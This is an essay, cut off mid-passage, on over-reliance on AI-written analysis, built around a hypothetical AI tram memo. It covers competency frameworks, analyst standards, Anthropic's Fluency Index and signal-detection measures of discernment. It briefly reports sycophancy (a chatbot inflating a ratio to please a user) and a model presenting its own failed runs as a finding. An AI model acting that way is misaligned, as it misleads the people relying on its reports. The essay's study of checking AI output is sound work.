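# Human discernment and diligence as safeguards in AI-assisted analysis

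## Over-reliance on AI analysis and the case for human competence

Analytical work produces a judgement backed by evidence and reasoning, such as a report, a diagnosis, a forecast or a data analysis. People now hand much of this work to AI systems, which still make mistakes. Over-reliance means accepting AI output that is wrong. The usual remedy is to advise users to judge the output critically, check it, and answer for whatever they pass on. The 4D AI Fluency Framework, developed by Rick Dakan and Joseph Feller, divides this advice into discernment and diligence. Discernment is the ability to tell sound AI output from unsound. Diligence is taking responsibility for AI-assisted work, which includes verifying it, being open about AI's part in it and vouching for the result.

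Whether the advice works is an empirical matter, and a lot depends on what exactly the person has to check.

### What the work looks like in late 2026

In the simplest case, a chatbot answers a question with a paragraph containing a handful of claims, and a reader who doubts one can look it up in a minute or two. Newer systems do more of the work. OpenAI says its model GPT-6 Astra can research a topic online, draft a summary in the user's own document editor, analyse scientific data and plot the results.

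The deep research agent, at the far end, takes a question and returns a finished report. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) give a simplified model of one in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*. The agent can send a query to a search engine, fetch the full text of a page, or stop. It searches and fetches until it has a pool of documents, then writes the report from them. On their account, a good report has to be grounded in the documents, consistent across them and complete as an answer to the question. The user normally reads the report but not the documents.

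The research group Epoch AI tested how close AI models come to the work of a competent employee by giving them tasks based on its own jobs. Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that six models attempted 11 realistic tasks, including writing short research reports and designing experiments. Each model got about as much context as a new hire would, plus a workspace and a Google account, and had one attempt with no human help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the items on which Epoch would grade a human's work. In November, Hong (2026) tested six models again in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, including the two newer models in the title, and none met the standard of a competent employee.

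Epoch's rubrics also cover things like whether a chart is too cluttered to read, so a score of 65% does not mean that a third of the sentences are false. The models already make basic charts well enough that Epoch dropped that task from the test. For the remaining tasks, Hong and colleagues note, a human still has to evaluate the output and fix each mistake. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) cites a survey in which knowledge workers described this change, from "doing" the work to "overseeing" it.

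### A memo about a tram line

Suppose a city is deciding whether to extend a tram line. An analyst in the transport department receives an AI-written memo that recommends the extension. The memo contains 100 checkable claims, 10 of which are wrong. The analyst doesn't know how many are wrong, or which ones.

Some of the ten might be plain false facts. For example, the memo might give the existing line 31,000 boardings a day when the operator counted 23,000. Such errors are commonly called hallucinations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for plausible but incorrect statements that a model produces when it is uncertain, and attributes them to training and grading. Most tests penalise a model for expressing uncertainty, so it scores better by guessing. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) uses the term more widely,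 for fluent content that is either inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence. Under this wider definition, which is more useful to anybody checking a report, a boarding figure with no evidence behind it is a hallucination even if it is correct.

Other errors involve citations. The memo might cite a nonexistent evaluation of a similar extension in another city, or a real evaluation that contains nothing like the claim attached to it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes these two errors. A search is enough to catch the first, but catching the second requires reading the source. The paper also reports results from DRACO, a benchmark of 100 tasks drawn from real use of the search service Perplexity, on which the best research agent scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy. These are again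 rubric scores, and they predate this autumn's models.

AI research systems can also lose track of sources internally. Many consist of several agents that pass information to one another, a process that Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) compare to a game of telephone in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* In one such system, AI-Q, they traced 84.7% of the errors in final reports to the orchestrator, the agent that coordinates the others. Roughly 31% of those errors were hallucinations and the rest were citation mistakes. Many of the faulty claims may therefore have had proper support at some stage but lost the link to it before the final report. A lost citation is less serious than a falsehood, but the analyst cannot tell the two apart without redoing the search.

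A faulty inference is harder to see, because every fact in it can be correct. In Epoch's test, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models. It set the limit on how much text they could produce too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it then presented these failures as a key finding about what those models could do. Checking the 22% figure would not have exposed the error, because the figure was accurate. A similar error in the tram memo might be a claim that another city's extension raised ridership by a fifth, when that city also halved its fares the same year.

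The memo may also omit something important. For example, the depot may have no room for more trams, and the memo may never mention it. An analyst could verify all 100 of the memo's claims and still miss this, because the omission isn't one of them. Yu and colleagues describe two ways an agent can produce such a gap. When sources conflict, it may rely on whichever it found early or most prominently, without reconciling them. As material accumulates over a long run, it may also focus on side details and lose track of constraints in the original request.

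The ten wrong claims may also be connected. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) examined whole research runs instead of only final reports, and its tests of six agents showed hallucinations from early steps spreading into later ones. If the false boarding count came in early, the revenue forecast and the benefit-cost ratio are probably based on it. An analyst who catches one error can therefore uncover several others, but until then the wrong figures agree with each other, which makes them look confirmed.

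### Four outcomes

For each claim, the analyst either accepts it or rejects it. (Rejecting covers striking it out, correcting it or sending it back.) Since the claim is either right or wrong, there are four possible outcomes. Say that the analyst rejects 12 claims, and that 6 of those really are wrong:

| | Analyst accepts | Analyst rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim is right (90)** | 84: appropriate reliance | 6: under-reliance |
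| **Claim is wrong (10)** | 4: over-reliance | 6: appropriate reliance |

Over-reliance is accepting wrong AI output, and under-reliance is rejecting correct AI output. Appropriate reliance is accepting correct output and rejecting wrong output, so it covers two cells of the table. The catch rate is the share of wrong claims that the analyst detects and rejects, here 6 out of 10.

Measuring the analyst's checking requires looking at right and wrong claims separately, because a single number from this table can mislead. The analyst made the correct decision on 90 claims. A colleague who accepted the whole memo unread would have matched that score, but would have let through all ten errors instead of four. Someone who rejected every claim would have caught all ten errors but had no memo left.

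Over-reliance also tends to do more harm than under-reliance. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) argues that a community health worker who rejects a chatbot's correct answer falls back on training and supervisors, while one who acts on a wrong answer may give the wrong dose. The same seems broadly true of the tram, where a needless rejection takes up an afternoon of the analyst's time, but a false cost estimate can end up in a council vote. This difference depends on having a decent fallback, though. If the alternative to the memo is a worse memo, under-reliance is no longer the less harmful mistake.

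Researchers have studied both mistakes since well before chatbots. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) trace the pair to Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 typology, which included the "misuse" and "disuse" of automation. They also stress that over-reliance is a behavior rather than a feeling. An analyst can thoroughly distrust the memo and still use it because the meeting is in an hour.

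People often confuse automation bias with over-reliance. Automation bias is the tendency to defer to an automated recommendation instead of seeking or weighing other evidence. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on algorithmic advice in hiring, gives the standard definition by Mosier and colleagues, which divides the resulting errors into two kinds. A commission error is following wrong advice. An omission error is failing to notice a problem because the system did not flag it, and the unmentioned depot would be an example. Automation bias is a disposition that can lead to over-reliance, but each can occur without the other. An analyst who accepts a correct claim without reading it shows the bias, though no error results. An analyst who accepts a wrong claim after carefully checking it against an outdated official table over-relies without showing the bias.

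Studies define over-reliance differently, which matters when comparing experiments. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found ten that used roughly the definition above. Another ten used a stricter one, which counts only cases where a person starts with the right answer and abandons it for the AI's wrong one. The remaining two took a third approach. The stricter definition isolates the AI's influence, since someone who was already wrong and agrees with a wrong AI may not have been swayed by it. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) measured this stricter kind of over-reliance in teams answering questions with AI help. The teams gave up a correct answer for a wrong one in only 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right, and missed 3.9% of the opportunities for the AI to help them. The first figure rose above 10% when the AI systems agreed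 with each other on a wrong answer.

The tram analyst, however, has no first answer to abandon, because nobody asked for an independent estimate of boardings before the memo arrived. The broad definition therefore fits AI-written reports better, even though people gave their own answer before seeing the AI's in 20 of the 22 studies in the review.

Accepting or rejecting claims one by one is a simplification. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that text from a language model can be partly right, and that a reader may agree with an argument but not follow the recommendation, or follow the recommendation without agreeing with the argument. Welzel and Vincent observe that most earlier experiments avoided this problem by using multiple-choice decisions with one correct option. Dividing the memo into 100 claims makes it possible to tally the results, but it treats a misdated footnote as being as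 serious as a wrong construction cost.

### The argument for relying on people

Behind the advice to be discerning and diligent there is an argument, which people seldom spell out. It might go like this:

1. People can tell sound AI output from unsound.
2. They will check when it matters.
3. Training can teach them to do both.
4. Responsibility for the result keeps them at it.
5. The AI system's own behaviour does not defeat their efforts.
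6. All of this goes on holding as AI improves.

Therefore, people who have the training and the responsibility will rarely accept AI analysis that is wrong in a way that matters.

The argument is that human competence can provide most of the protection against errors in AI analysis. People don't need to catch every error, only enough of the important ones that the remaining errors are tolerable for the decision at hand. This is compatible with other safeguards, such as better models or interfaces that slow the user down. The following sections examine the premises in turn.

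Telling sound claims from unsound ones means responding differently to the 10 wrong claims than to the 90 right ones. Becoming more suspicious of the whole memo is only scepticism, a general readiness to reject AI output whether or not it is wrong, and it leads the analyst to reject claims from both rows of the table.

Judgement alone isn't enough, because a false boarding count looks exactly like a true one on the page. At some point the analyst has to check the operator's statistics. The share of errors caught is the share of wrong claims the analyst checks multiplied by the share of those they recognise as wrong. If the analyst checks half of the wrong claims and recognises the error in 80% of those, the catch rate is 40%. Someone who measured only the 80% would be far too optimistic. Nobody verifies 100 claims for every memo, so the analyst also has to guess where an error would change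 the recommendation.

The argument can guide policy because it assumes that discernment can be taught. If some people were good at it and others were not, regardless of training, telling everyone to be discerning would achieve little, and employers would do better to choose their checkers carefully. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend teaching users how AI systems work and where they fail, but warn of diminishing returns if the systems themselves encourage over-reliance.

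Checking is dull, and analysts need a reason to keep doing it. If 90 of every 100 claims are right, nine out of ten random checks will find no error. Making analysts sign the memo, and so take responsibility for it, is supposed to give them that reason. But lawyers have filed briefs citing cases that AI had invented, even though they answer to a court for their citations.

Language models write fluently and confidently whether or not they are right, and they tend towards sycophancy, agreeing with what the user already believes. An analyst who favoured the extension from the start may well get a memo that favours it too. A system could also make the job easier, for instance by marking the figures it is least sure of, so this premise depends partly on developers' choices.

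Better models make fewer mistakes, so there is less for anyone to catch. But Ibrahim and colleagues argue that the mistakes also become harder to detect as the output around them grows more convincing. If next year's memo has one wrong claim in 100 instead of ten in 100, an analyst who checks claims at random will find nothing wrong 99 times out of 100, and the remaining error may be one that only the best available model could have made.

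## How competency frameworks define discernment and diligence

A competency framework lists what people should know and be able to do. The tram analyst's employer would want one that explains what discernment and diligence involve once the memo arrives and, ideally, offers a way to find out whether the analyst has them. Most frameworks for AI users describe these competencies in general terms and leave assessment to others.

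### The 4D AI Fluency Framework

Rick Dakan, a professor of creative technologies at Ringling College of Art and Design, and Joseph Feller, a professor of information systems at University College Cork, developed the 4D framework with Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. *The AI Fluency Framework* (Dakan and Feller, 2025) defines AI fluency as working with AI effectively, efficiently, ethically and safely. They call the framework both descriptive and normative, so it covers how people work with AI and how they should.

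The two professors and Anthropic also produced free courses on the framework, with support from Ireland's Higher Education Authority. The introductory course has 12 lessons and takes three to four hours. Universities have begun to adopt the framework. For example, UT Austin's *The AI Fluency Framework* recommends the course and an AI tutor on the same material to people at the university.

Two of the four competencies, delegation and description, apply before there is any output to judge. Delegation is setting goals and deciding whether, when and how to use AI. The tram analyst might let an AI system summarise evaluations from other cities but have a person make the final recommendation. Description is explaining the goal well enough to get useful output, for instance by specifying that the memo is for councillors, must use the operator's own figures and should include the case against the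 extension. Good delegation and description might reduce the number of wrong claims in the memo from ten to five, but the analyst would still need discernment and diligence to deal with the rest.

Dakan and Feller also distinguish three modes of use. In automation, the AI carries out a specific instruction, such as turning a table of boardings into a chart. In augmentation, the person and the AI work on something together, going back and forth. In agency, the person configures the AI to work independently, shaping its knowledge and general behaviour without dictating each action. Using a deep research agent is closest to agency, since the analyst who requests a memo doesn't choose the searches behind it. The same four competencies apply in every mode, although the analyst can see much less of the work when an agent does it.

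### Applying discernment to the memo

Anthropic's *AI Fluency*, a glossary of the framework's terms, divides discernment into three parts. One of them, product discernment, is evaluating the quality of what the AI produces, including its accuracy, appropriateness, coherence and relevance. An analyst who knows the tram line might sense that 31,000 boardings a day is too many. Someone new to the job could only judge whether the figure fits the rest of the memo, which it does, because the revenue forecast depends on the same false number. The definition lists accuracy and coherence together, although a reader can judge coherence from the page and usually can't judge accuracy that way.

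Process discernment is evaluating how the AI arrived at its output, looking for logical errors, lapses in attention and inappropriate reasoning steps. The memo's claim about the other city needs this kind of evaluation. Ridership there did rise by a fifth after the extension, but the analyst has to ask what else changed that year to discover that fares had halved. The missing depot might count as a lapse in attention.

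Process discernment is difficult when the analyst can't see how the AI reached its answer. In a conversation, the analyst can follow an argument as it develops and ask about each step. But with a research agent, the analyst normally sees only the finished memo, and the reasoning in it may differ from the process that produced it.

Performance discernment means evaluating how the AI behaves during the interaction and whether its communication style is effective for the user's needs. Suppose the analyst complains that the benefit-cost ratio looks low, and the chatbot immediately offers a higher one without new evidence. A user with performance discernment would notice this and distrust the new ratio. The glossary's wording is a bit too weak, because agreement feels effective to the person who receives it. The definition works only if the user needs a correct memo rather than a pleasant exchange.

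### Applying diligence to the memo

Diligence has three parts as well. Creation diligence means thinking carefully about which AI systems to use and how to interact with them. The analyst might pick a system that links every figure to its source and keep contractors' confidential bids out of the chat.

Transparency diligence means being honest about AI's role with everyone who needs to know. The head of the transport department presumably needs to know, since they may check the boarding figures differently if they think a colleague compiled them. Under this definition, the analyst decides whether the councillors or the residents along the route also need to know.

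Deployment diligence means taking responsibility for verifying and vouching for the outputs one uses or shares. Here the analyst checks the operator's statistics, finds a figure of 23,000 boardings, corrects the memo, and only then signs it.

The argument for relying on people depends most on deployment diligence, but the glossary doesn't specify how much checking that requires. If the analyst verifies 20 of the 100 claims at random, they will on average check two of the ten wrong ones and leave the other eight unexamined. The glossary has no rule for choosing which claims to check, deciding when to stop or judging whether a source is good enough to check against. A framework meant for every kind of work, from illustration to payroll, probably couldn't have one. Without one, two analysts can both sincerely believe they have been diligent after doing very different amounts of checking.

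Discernment and diligence also overlap. The glossary puts accuracy under discernment and verification under diligence, but people usually verify a figure to find out whether it is accurate. When Anthropic later measured how people use Claude, it counted fact-checking as discernment. The overlap hardly matters in a course, but it matters when reading research, because a result about "discernment" could reflect good judgement, hard work or both.

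### AI literacy frameworks for schools and workplaces

Governments and international bodies have also written frameworks, usually under the name of AI literacy, which means knowing how AI systems work and fail and being able to use and evaluate them. The OECD and European Union's *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2026) is for primary and secondary schools. Rowe (2026), announcing the final version in June under the same title, reports that over 2,000 people gave feedback on the 2025 draft.

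The final version contains 19 competences in four domains: engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and shaping it. One competence is to evaluate whether AI outputs "should be accepted, revised or rejected", which is almost exactly the decision the tram analyst faces for each claim. At the basic level, learners understand why AI output needs verifying and how to do it. At the intermediate level, they verify it against trusted sources. In one classroom task, pupils plan a tourist's visit to their hometown and check AI restaurant recommendations against other sources for any that are outdated, inaccurate or hallucinated. Advanced learners justify their decisions, for instance by using primary and secondary sources to argue which of several AI-generated interpretations of a historical event belongs in a final report.

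A justified decision can still be wrong. A pupil could give careful reasons for rejecting a true account, and the framework doesn't specify how often an advanced learner should be right.

The OECD and EU framework is more specific about timing. Under "managing AI", advanced learners set up checkpoints, monitor progress against success criteria and change the division of work between people and AI if necessary. For the tram memo, the department could decide in advance that nobody drafts the recommendation until someone has confirmed the boarding and cost figures. That checkpoint would have stopped the false boarding count before it reached the revenue forecast.

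A test related to this framework is due in 2029, when PISA, the OECD's international assessment of 15-year-olds, is to cover media and AI literacy. In a first draft of the assessment, *Navigating an Evolving Digital World*, Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues (2026) suggest that students might have to distinguish an AI text generator's accurate responses from erroneous or manipulative ones. Such a task has right and wrong answers, so it could measure how many errors a student catches and how many correct responses the student rejects. They also plan longer tasks in simulated online environments, because students' answers to abstract multiple-choice questions may not match what they would do in practice.

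UNESCO launched two frameworks in 2024, one for students and one for teachers. According to UNESCO New Zealand's *UNESCO AI competency Framework for Students and Teachers*, they are meant to guide countries in helping both groups engage with AI safely, ethically and responsibly. The core competencies for students include the ethics of AI and a "human-centred mindset", which involves understanding and asserting their agency in relation to AI. An analyst with this mindset would reasonably insist that the recommendation on the tram line is a human decision, but could still sign a memo containing ten errors.

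In February, the U.S. Department of Labor (2026) issued an AI literacy framework for workers as voluntary guidance for training programmes. It has five content areas: understanding AI principles, exploring uses, directing AI effectively, evaluating outputs and using AI responsibly. The fourth area comes closest to a checklist for the tram memo. Under it, workers should check output against trusted sources for false claims, outdated references and fabricated content, and look for incomplete answers, missing steps, flawed logic and faulty assumptions. An analyst who did all of this well would find the false boarding count, the invented evaluation, the missing depot and the problem with the fares.

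In its guidance on responsible use, the U.S. Department of Labor says that workers remain responsible for what they produce with AI and should scrutinise it more closely when the stakes are higher. This gives workers some idea of where to focus their effort. But the department lets each training programme define the approach that best delivers "measurable" skills in its own setting. It does not set a pass mark or specify what share of errors an AI-literate worker should be able to catch.

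One item on the department's list could conflict with the others. Under it, workers should check that an output fits their strategic intent, including whether it supports the right message. If the transport department wants the extension, a memo that inflates ridership would pass this test. The framework doesn't rank the test below accuracy, so an analyst under pressure could easily put the message first.

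### Older standards for analysts

Intelligence and investment analysts had professional standards long before chatbots could write reports. These standards concern the analysis itself, so they apply to a memo whether a person or an AI drafted it.

US intelligence agencies follow Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which the Belfer Center (2024) at Harvard traces to a 2004 law that drew on the findings of the commissions on the September 11 attacks and on weapons of mass destruction. The current text is *Analytic Standards* (2015, later amended), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). It requires analysis to be objective, politically independent, timely and based on all available sources. Analysis must also meet nine "tradecraft" standards, which include describing the quality of sources, separating evidence from assumptions and judgements, and assessing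 plausible alternative hypotheses. The directive also bars analysts from shaping an assessment to advocate a policy, which rules out judging an assessment by whether it supports the right message.

A tram memo written to this standard would be easier to check than ordinary fluent prose. The writer would disclose that the boarding figure came from, say, a consultant's old estimate, state that room at the depot is an assumption, and consider whether cheaper fares explain the other city's growth. If an AI system wrote the memo, some of these disclosures could also be wrong, but the analyst would know which claims to check.

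ICD 203 also assigns numerical ranges to words of probability, such as 55–80% for "likely" and 80–95% for "very likely". If an analyst describes 100 developments as likely, between 55 and 80 of them should happen, and a supervisor with good records can check whether they did. ODNI adds that analysts shouldn't avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong. This rules out the strategy of the colleague who never passes on an error because they reject every claim in the memo.

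Intelligence agencies must regularly evaluate their reports against these standards and train analysts in them every year. Someone who rates a report soon after publication can see whether it states its assumptions but can't yet know whether its forecasts will come true, so the evaluation isn't a count of errors. *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound* (van Gelder, 2019) raises questions about the efficiency of the scale that raters use and its treatment of expertise.

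The CFA Institute is a professional body for investment analysts. Its *Standard V(A) Diligence and Reasonable Basis* (2024) requires members to be diligent, independent and thorough, and to have "a reasonable and adequate basis" for any analysis or recommendation. Members may use other people's research only after reasonable efforts to determine that it is sound, considering its assumptions, rigour, date and objectivity. They must not rely on a source they have reason to suspect is unreliable. Read strictly, this would bar members from relying on a memo writer known to get one claim in ten wrong, at least until someone had checked the claims.

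The standard also covers quantitative models and other analytical tools. Users must understand a model's assumptions and limitations and make reasonable efforts to test its output before they build it into their work, but they needn't be experts in every technical detail. The 4D framework partly covers this under creation diligence, but the CFA Institute's standard is more demanding. The transport department could follow the institute's approach by having the AI system write memos on ten older tram projects with known results and counting the mistakes. This would give it some idea of how many errors to expect in the new memo and what kind. *AI in Investment Management* (CFA Institute, 2024) applies the standard to a case of AI use in investment decisions.

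The standard's worked examples clarify what "reasonable" means. In one, a fund manager trades on a credit model that he understands only superficially. An error in the model leads to bad trades, and both he and the colleague who neglected the model have violated the standard. In another, a firm validates each component of its trading strategy separately but never tests the whole strategy. The components work against each other in extreme conditions, and the client suffers huge losses. This is also a violation. An analyst who verifies each of the memo's 100 claims but never asks whether together they support the extension makes much the same mistake.

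In a third example, an adviser researches a hedge fund's record, managers, fees and risks, then recommends it to a client who accepts high risk. Six months later the fund has lost 60% of its value, but the adviser did not violate the standard because the recommendation had a reasonable basis at the time. Diligence in this sense depends on the work that goes into a judgement. Luck can affect whether any single judgement turns out to be right, so firms also need to look at results over many cases. The CFA Institute therefore advises them to develop measurable criteria for the accuracy of recommendations over time.

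| Framework or standard | What a person has to do | What it leaves vague | Testable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4D framework, Dakan and Feller | Evaluate the output, the process and the AI's behaviour; choose tools with care, disclose AI's role, verify and vouch | How much to verify, and against what | No measure of errors caught |
| AI literacy for schools, OECD and European Union | Accept, revise or reject outputs and justify the decision; set checkpoints | How often the decision should be right | None in the framework, but PISA 2029 may provide one |
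| Student framework, UNESCO New Zealand | Assert agency towards AI and use it ethically | What agency means for checking a particular output | No measure of errors caught |
| AI literacy for workers, U.S. Department of Labor | Check accuracy, completeness and logic; remain accountable | How much scrutiny high stakes require | Left to each training programme |
| ICD 203, ODNI | Describe sources, state assumptions and probabilities, weigh alternatives | How to judge accuracy before events unfold | Whether forecasts come true as often as stated |
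| Standard V(A), CFA Institute | Have a reasonable basis, check outside research, test models before use | What is "reasonable" in a new kind of case | Accuracy of recommendations over time, which firms are advised to track |

The two older standards give the most useful account of good checking, and only they connect it to whether the analysis turned out to be right. They can be specific because they apply to a single profession whose members already know a lot about their subject, while a general framework for AI users can't depend on that knowledge.

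### Measuring fluency in Claude conversations

Anthropic (2026) tried to measure the 4D competencies in its AI Fluency Index. Its researchers used the framework to define 24 behaviours, 11 of which can be observed in a conversation with Claude. They studied 9,830 Claude.ai conversations from one week in January 2026, all with several exchanges and some substance. Claude Sonnet 4 classified each of the 11 behaviours as present or absent in each conversation.

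Users iterated and refined in 85.7% of the conversations, building on earlier exchanges instead of accepting the first response. They clarified their goal in 51.1%. They evaluated Claude's work much less often, identifying missing context in 20.3% of the conversations, questioning Claude's reasoning in 15.8% and checking facts in only 8.7%.

The most relevant result for analytical work concerns what Anthropic calls artifacts, which include documents, code and interactive tools. Claude produced an artifact in 1,209 of the conversations. In those, users gave more direction than in the other 8,621 but did less evaluating:

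| Behaviour | With an artifact | Without | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifies the goal | 64.0% | 49.3% | +14.7 |
| Specifies format | 42.8% | 28.3% | +14.5 |
| Provides examples | 52.9% | 39.5% | +13.4 |
| Identifies missing context | 15.8% | 21.0% | -5.2 |
| Checks facts | 5.5% | 9.2% | -3.7 |
| Questions reasoning | 13.0% | 16.2% | -3.1 |

(Rounding affects the last difference.) Fact-checking fell by 3.7 percentage points when there was an artifact, which made it 40% less common. With this many conversations, none of the three drops is likely to be due to chance.

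Anthropic offers three possible explanations. First, people may treat a polished output as finished because it looks finished. If so, the tram analyst may check the memo less carefully because it arrives with headings and a neat table of costs. Second, people may ask for artifacts when facts matter less, as in designing an app's interface. Third, they may check the output elsewhere, by running the code or showing the draft to a colleague. The Index's data can't distinguish between these explanations. It also doesn't report documents separately from code, which would help because the second and third explanations seem much more plausible for an app than for a policy memo.

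Users questioned Claude's reasoning in 17.9% of the conversations where they iterated and in 3.2% of the rest. Anthropic concludes that people should stay in the conversation and push back. But longer conversations give users more chances to question something, which could explain part of the gap. People who care more about a task may also both iterate and question more. Anthropic acknowledges that its findings are correlational and leaves to future work whether encouraging iteration would increase critical evaluation.

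The artifact result is a little harder to dismiss on these grounds. Users iterated in 94.1% of the conversations with artifacts and 84.5% of those without. More iteration generally goes with more evaluation, but users evaluated less when Claude made an artifact.

The numbers have other limitations. The users were probably early adopters, and the data cover one week on one company's website. A yes-or-no classification treats one casual question the same as an hour of close questioning. The classifier was itself a Claude model. Its results were stable across days and six languages, but they would also be stable if it consistently missed some type of fact-checking. The manual review Anthropic describes covered 200 chats that had been screened out, not the classification of the behaviours.

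Checks made outside the chat are also invisible. An analyst who opens the operator's website in another tab and corrects the boarding figure in the memo would count as having checked nothing. Someone who types "are you sure?" after a correct claim might get credit for questioning Claude's reasoning. The 8.7% is therefore a poor estimate of how often people check facts, and could be far too low.

Diligence is the only one of the framework's four competencies for which the Index currently measures no behaviours. Being honest about AI's role and thinking through the consequences of sharing its output, which are both part of diligence, are among the 13 behaviours that happen outside the chat. Anthropic calls these 13 "arguably some of the most consequential" and plans to study them with qualitative methods.

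Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the framework. It sells Claude, helped to develop the framework and shares the copyright in the teaching materials. Its staff ran the study on the company's own users, with Dakan and Feller as co-authors. Holding users responsible for errors suits a company whose product makes them, and the advice to "stay in the conversation" could encourage people to use that product more. On the other hand, the course materials are free to reuse, delegation includes the decision not to use AI, and Anthropic published an unfavorable result about its product. The commercial interest doesn't make the definitions wrong, but it is a good reason to want evidence from people who don't sell AI.

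### From behaviour to fewer errors

Researchers can define discernment and count how often people seem to practise it, but to show that errors fall, they also have to know which of the AI's claims were wrong. The Index doesn't include that information. Its scores don't distinguish between a user who challenged a false boarding count and one who challenged a true one, so a rise in discernment scores could mean only that people had become more sceptical.

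Asking people to rate their confidence in their skills doesn't solve the problem. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (Gogovi, 2026) found that students' confidence in detecting hallucinations rose by 1.45 standard deviations over a semester, a very large gain. But the survey measured their confidence, which can rise even if they don't find any more hallucinations.

Researchers could directly test whether a course in the framework improves discernment by giving the tram memo, whose errors are known, to analysts who have taken the course and analysts who haven't. They would count the wrong claims each group accepted and the right claims it rejected. Suppose the untrained analysts catch six of the ten errors on average and wrongly reject six of the 90 correct claims. If the trained analysts catch eight errors and still reject only six correct claims, the course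 has improved their discernment. If they catch eight but reject 30 correct claims, they have mostly become more likely to reject any claim, right or wrong.

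## Discernment, or telling sound AI analysis from unsound

The argument for relying on people begins with the premise that they can tell sound AI output from unsound. Catching most errors doesn't prove this, because people can do that through scepticism alone. Signal detection theory, which psychologists have used since the 1960s, separates scepticism from discernment.

### Sensitivity and scepticism

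In a simple model of discernment, the analyst rates each claim in the memo by how sound it seems. True claims seem sounder than false ones on average, but the two groups overlap because some false figures look ordinary and some true ones look odd. The analyst picks a cut-off, accepts every claim above it and rejects the rest. The result depends on how well the analyst can separate the two groups, which comes from what they know and notice, and on where they set the cut-off, which comes from how sceptical they are.

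Sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two groups in standard deviations. Nobody can observe an analyst's impressions, but their decisions are enough for an estimate:

d′ = z(share of right claims accepted) − z(share of wrong claims accepted)

Here z converts a share into standard-deviation units on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Someone who accepts right and wrong claims at the same rate has a d′ of zero, however many claims they reject. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies the formula to language models that have to decide when to act. It also measures the cut-off with the criterion, c, which is half the sum of the two z values with the sign reversed. A higher c means more scepticism.

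Three analysts might handle the memo like this:

| Analyst | Right claims accepted | Wrong claims accepted | d′ | c | Errors caught (of 10) | Right claims rejected (of 90) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 50% | 1.3 | −0.6 | 5 | 9 |
| B | 70% | 22% | 1.3 | +0.1 | 7.8 | 27 |
| C | 90% | 20% | 2.1 | −0.2 | 8 | 9 |

For A, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(50%) is 0, so d′ is 1.28. B's values are 0.52 and −0.77, which give a d′ of about 1.3, so B is more sceptical than A but no more discerning. C's values are 1.28 and −0.84, which give a d′ of 2.12.

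B and C catch almost the same number of errors, but B rejects 27 true claims and C rejects nine. A head of department who looked only at catch rates would think them equally good. A could match B's results just by being stricter, but would have to know or notice something new to match C's.

B's scepticism may well make B a better person to have than A. Compared with A, B rejects 18 more right claims and catches 2.8 more errors, or about six needless rejections per extra error caught. That is worthwhile if presenting a false construction cost to the council is more than six times as bad as a wasted check. But the ratio rises quickly as someone tries to catch more errors. To catch 95% of them, someone with the sensitivity of A or B would have to reject nearly two thirds of the right claims, while C would have to reject about a third.

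The formula can also show whether a course in AI fluency has worked. In the earlier example, the untrained analysts have a d′ of about 1.75. If trained analysts catch two more errors without rejecting any more right claims, their d′ rises to 2.3. If they catch the same two errors but reject 30 right claims, it falls to 1.3, which means the course has made them warier but worse at telling right claims from wrong ones.

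These estimates are rough because the formula assumes that both groups of impressions follow normal curves with the same spread, and because they are based on only ten wrong claims. If C had caught nine errors instead of eight, the estimate would have risen from 2.1 to 2.6. Researchers need many AI errors to measure anyone's discernment with much confidence.

### How well people judge AI advice

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets with over 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people, including dermatologists who examined skin lesions and lay people who judged deepfakes, news headlines and hotel reviews. The AI systems were right 77% of the time.

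The AI contradicted the person's first judgement in about a third of cases, and these are the ones that test discernment. In them, people switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. This gives a d′ of about 0.4, well below even analyst A's. People were also more sceptical than analyst B and mostly kept their first judgement.

Berger and colleagues compared this with the answers of a second person who judged the same disputed cases without seeing the AI's answer. That person gave the same answer as the AI 71% of the time when the AI was right and 53% when it was wrong, for a d′ of about 0.5. So people who considered the AI's advice were no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones than people who did the task without it.

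Several of these datasets are older than ChatGPT, and in the main comparison the AI supplied only an answer or a probability, which seems to give people nothing to discern. A chatbot supplies reasons, which a reader might be able to assess.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested people on AI advice that came with reasons. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether a household robot should carry out an instruction, whether an AI system's message was deceptive, and which statements about a foreign culture were true. Three people answered each question unaided, and three answered it with each of two forms of AI help. In one form, the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 offered up to three candidate answers in random order, each with a short rationale, and the person then chose an answer.

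Unaided, the groups of three got 62.5% of the questions right. With the candidate answers they got 61.7%, so the help seems to have made almost no difference. But on the questions that Sonnet got wrong when it answered alone, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Sonnet alone was right on 65.3% of the questions, so for every 1,000 questions the numbers look like this:

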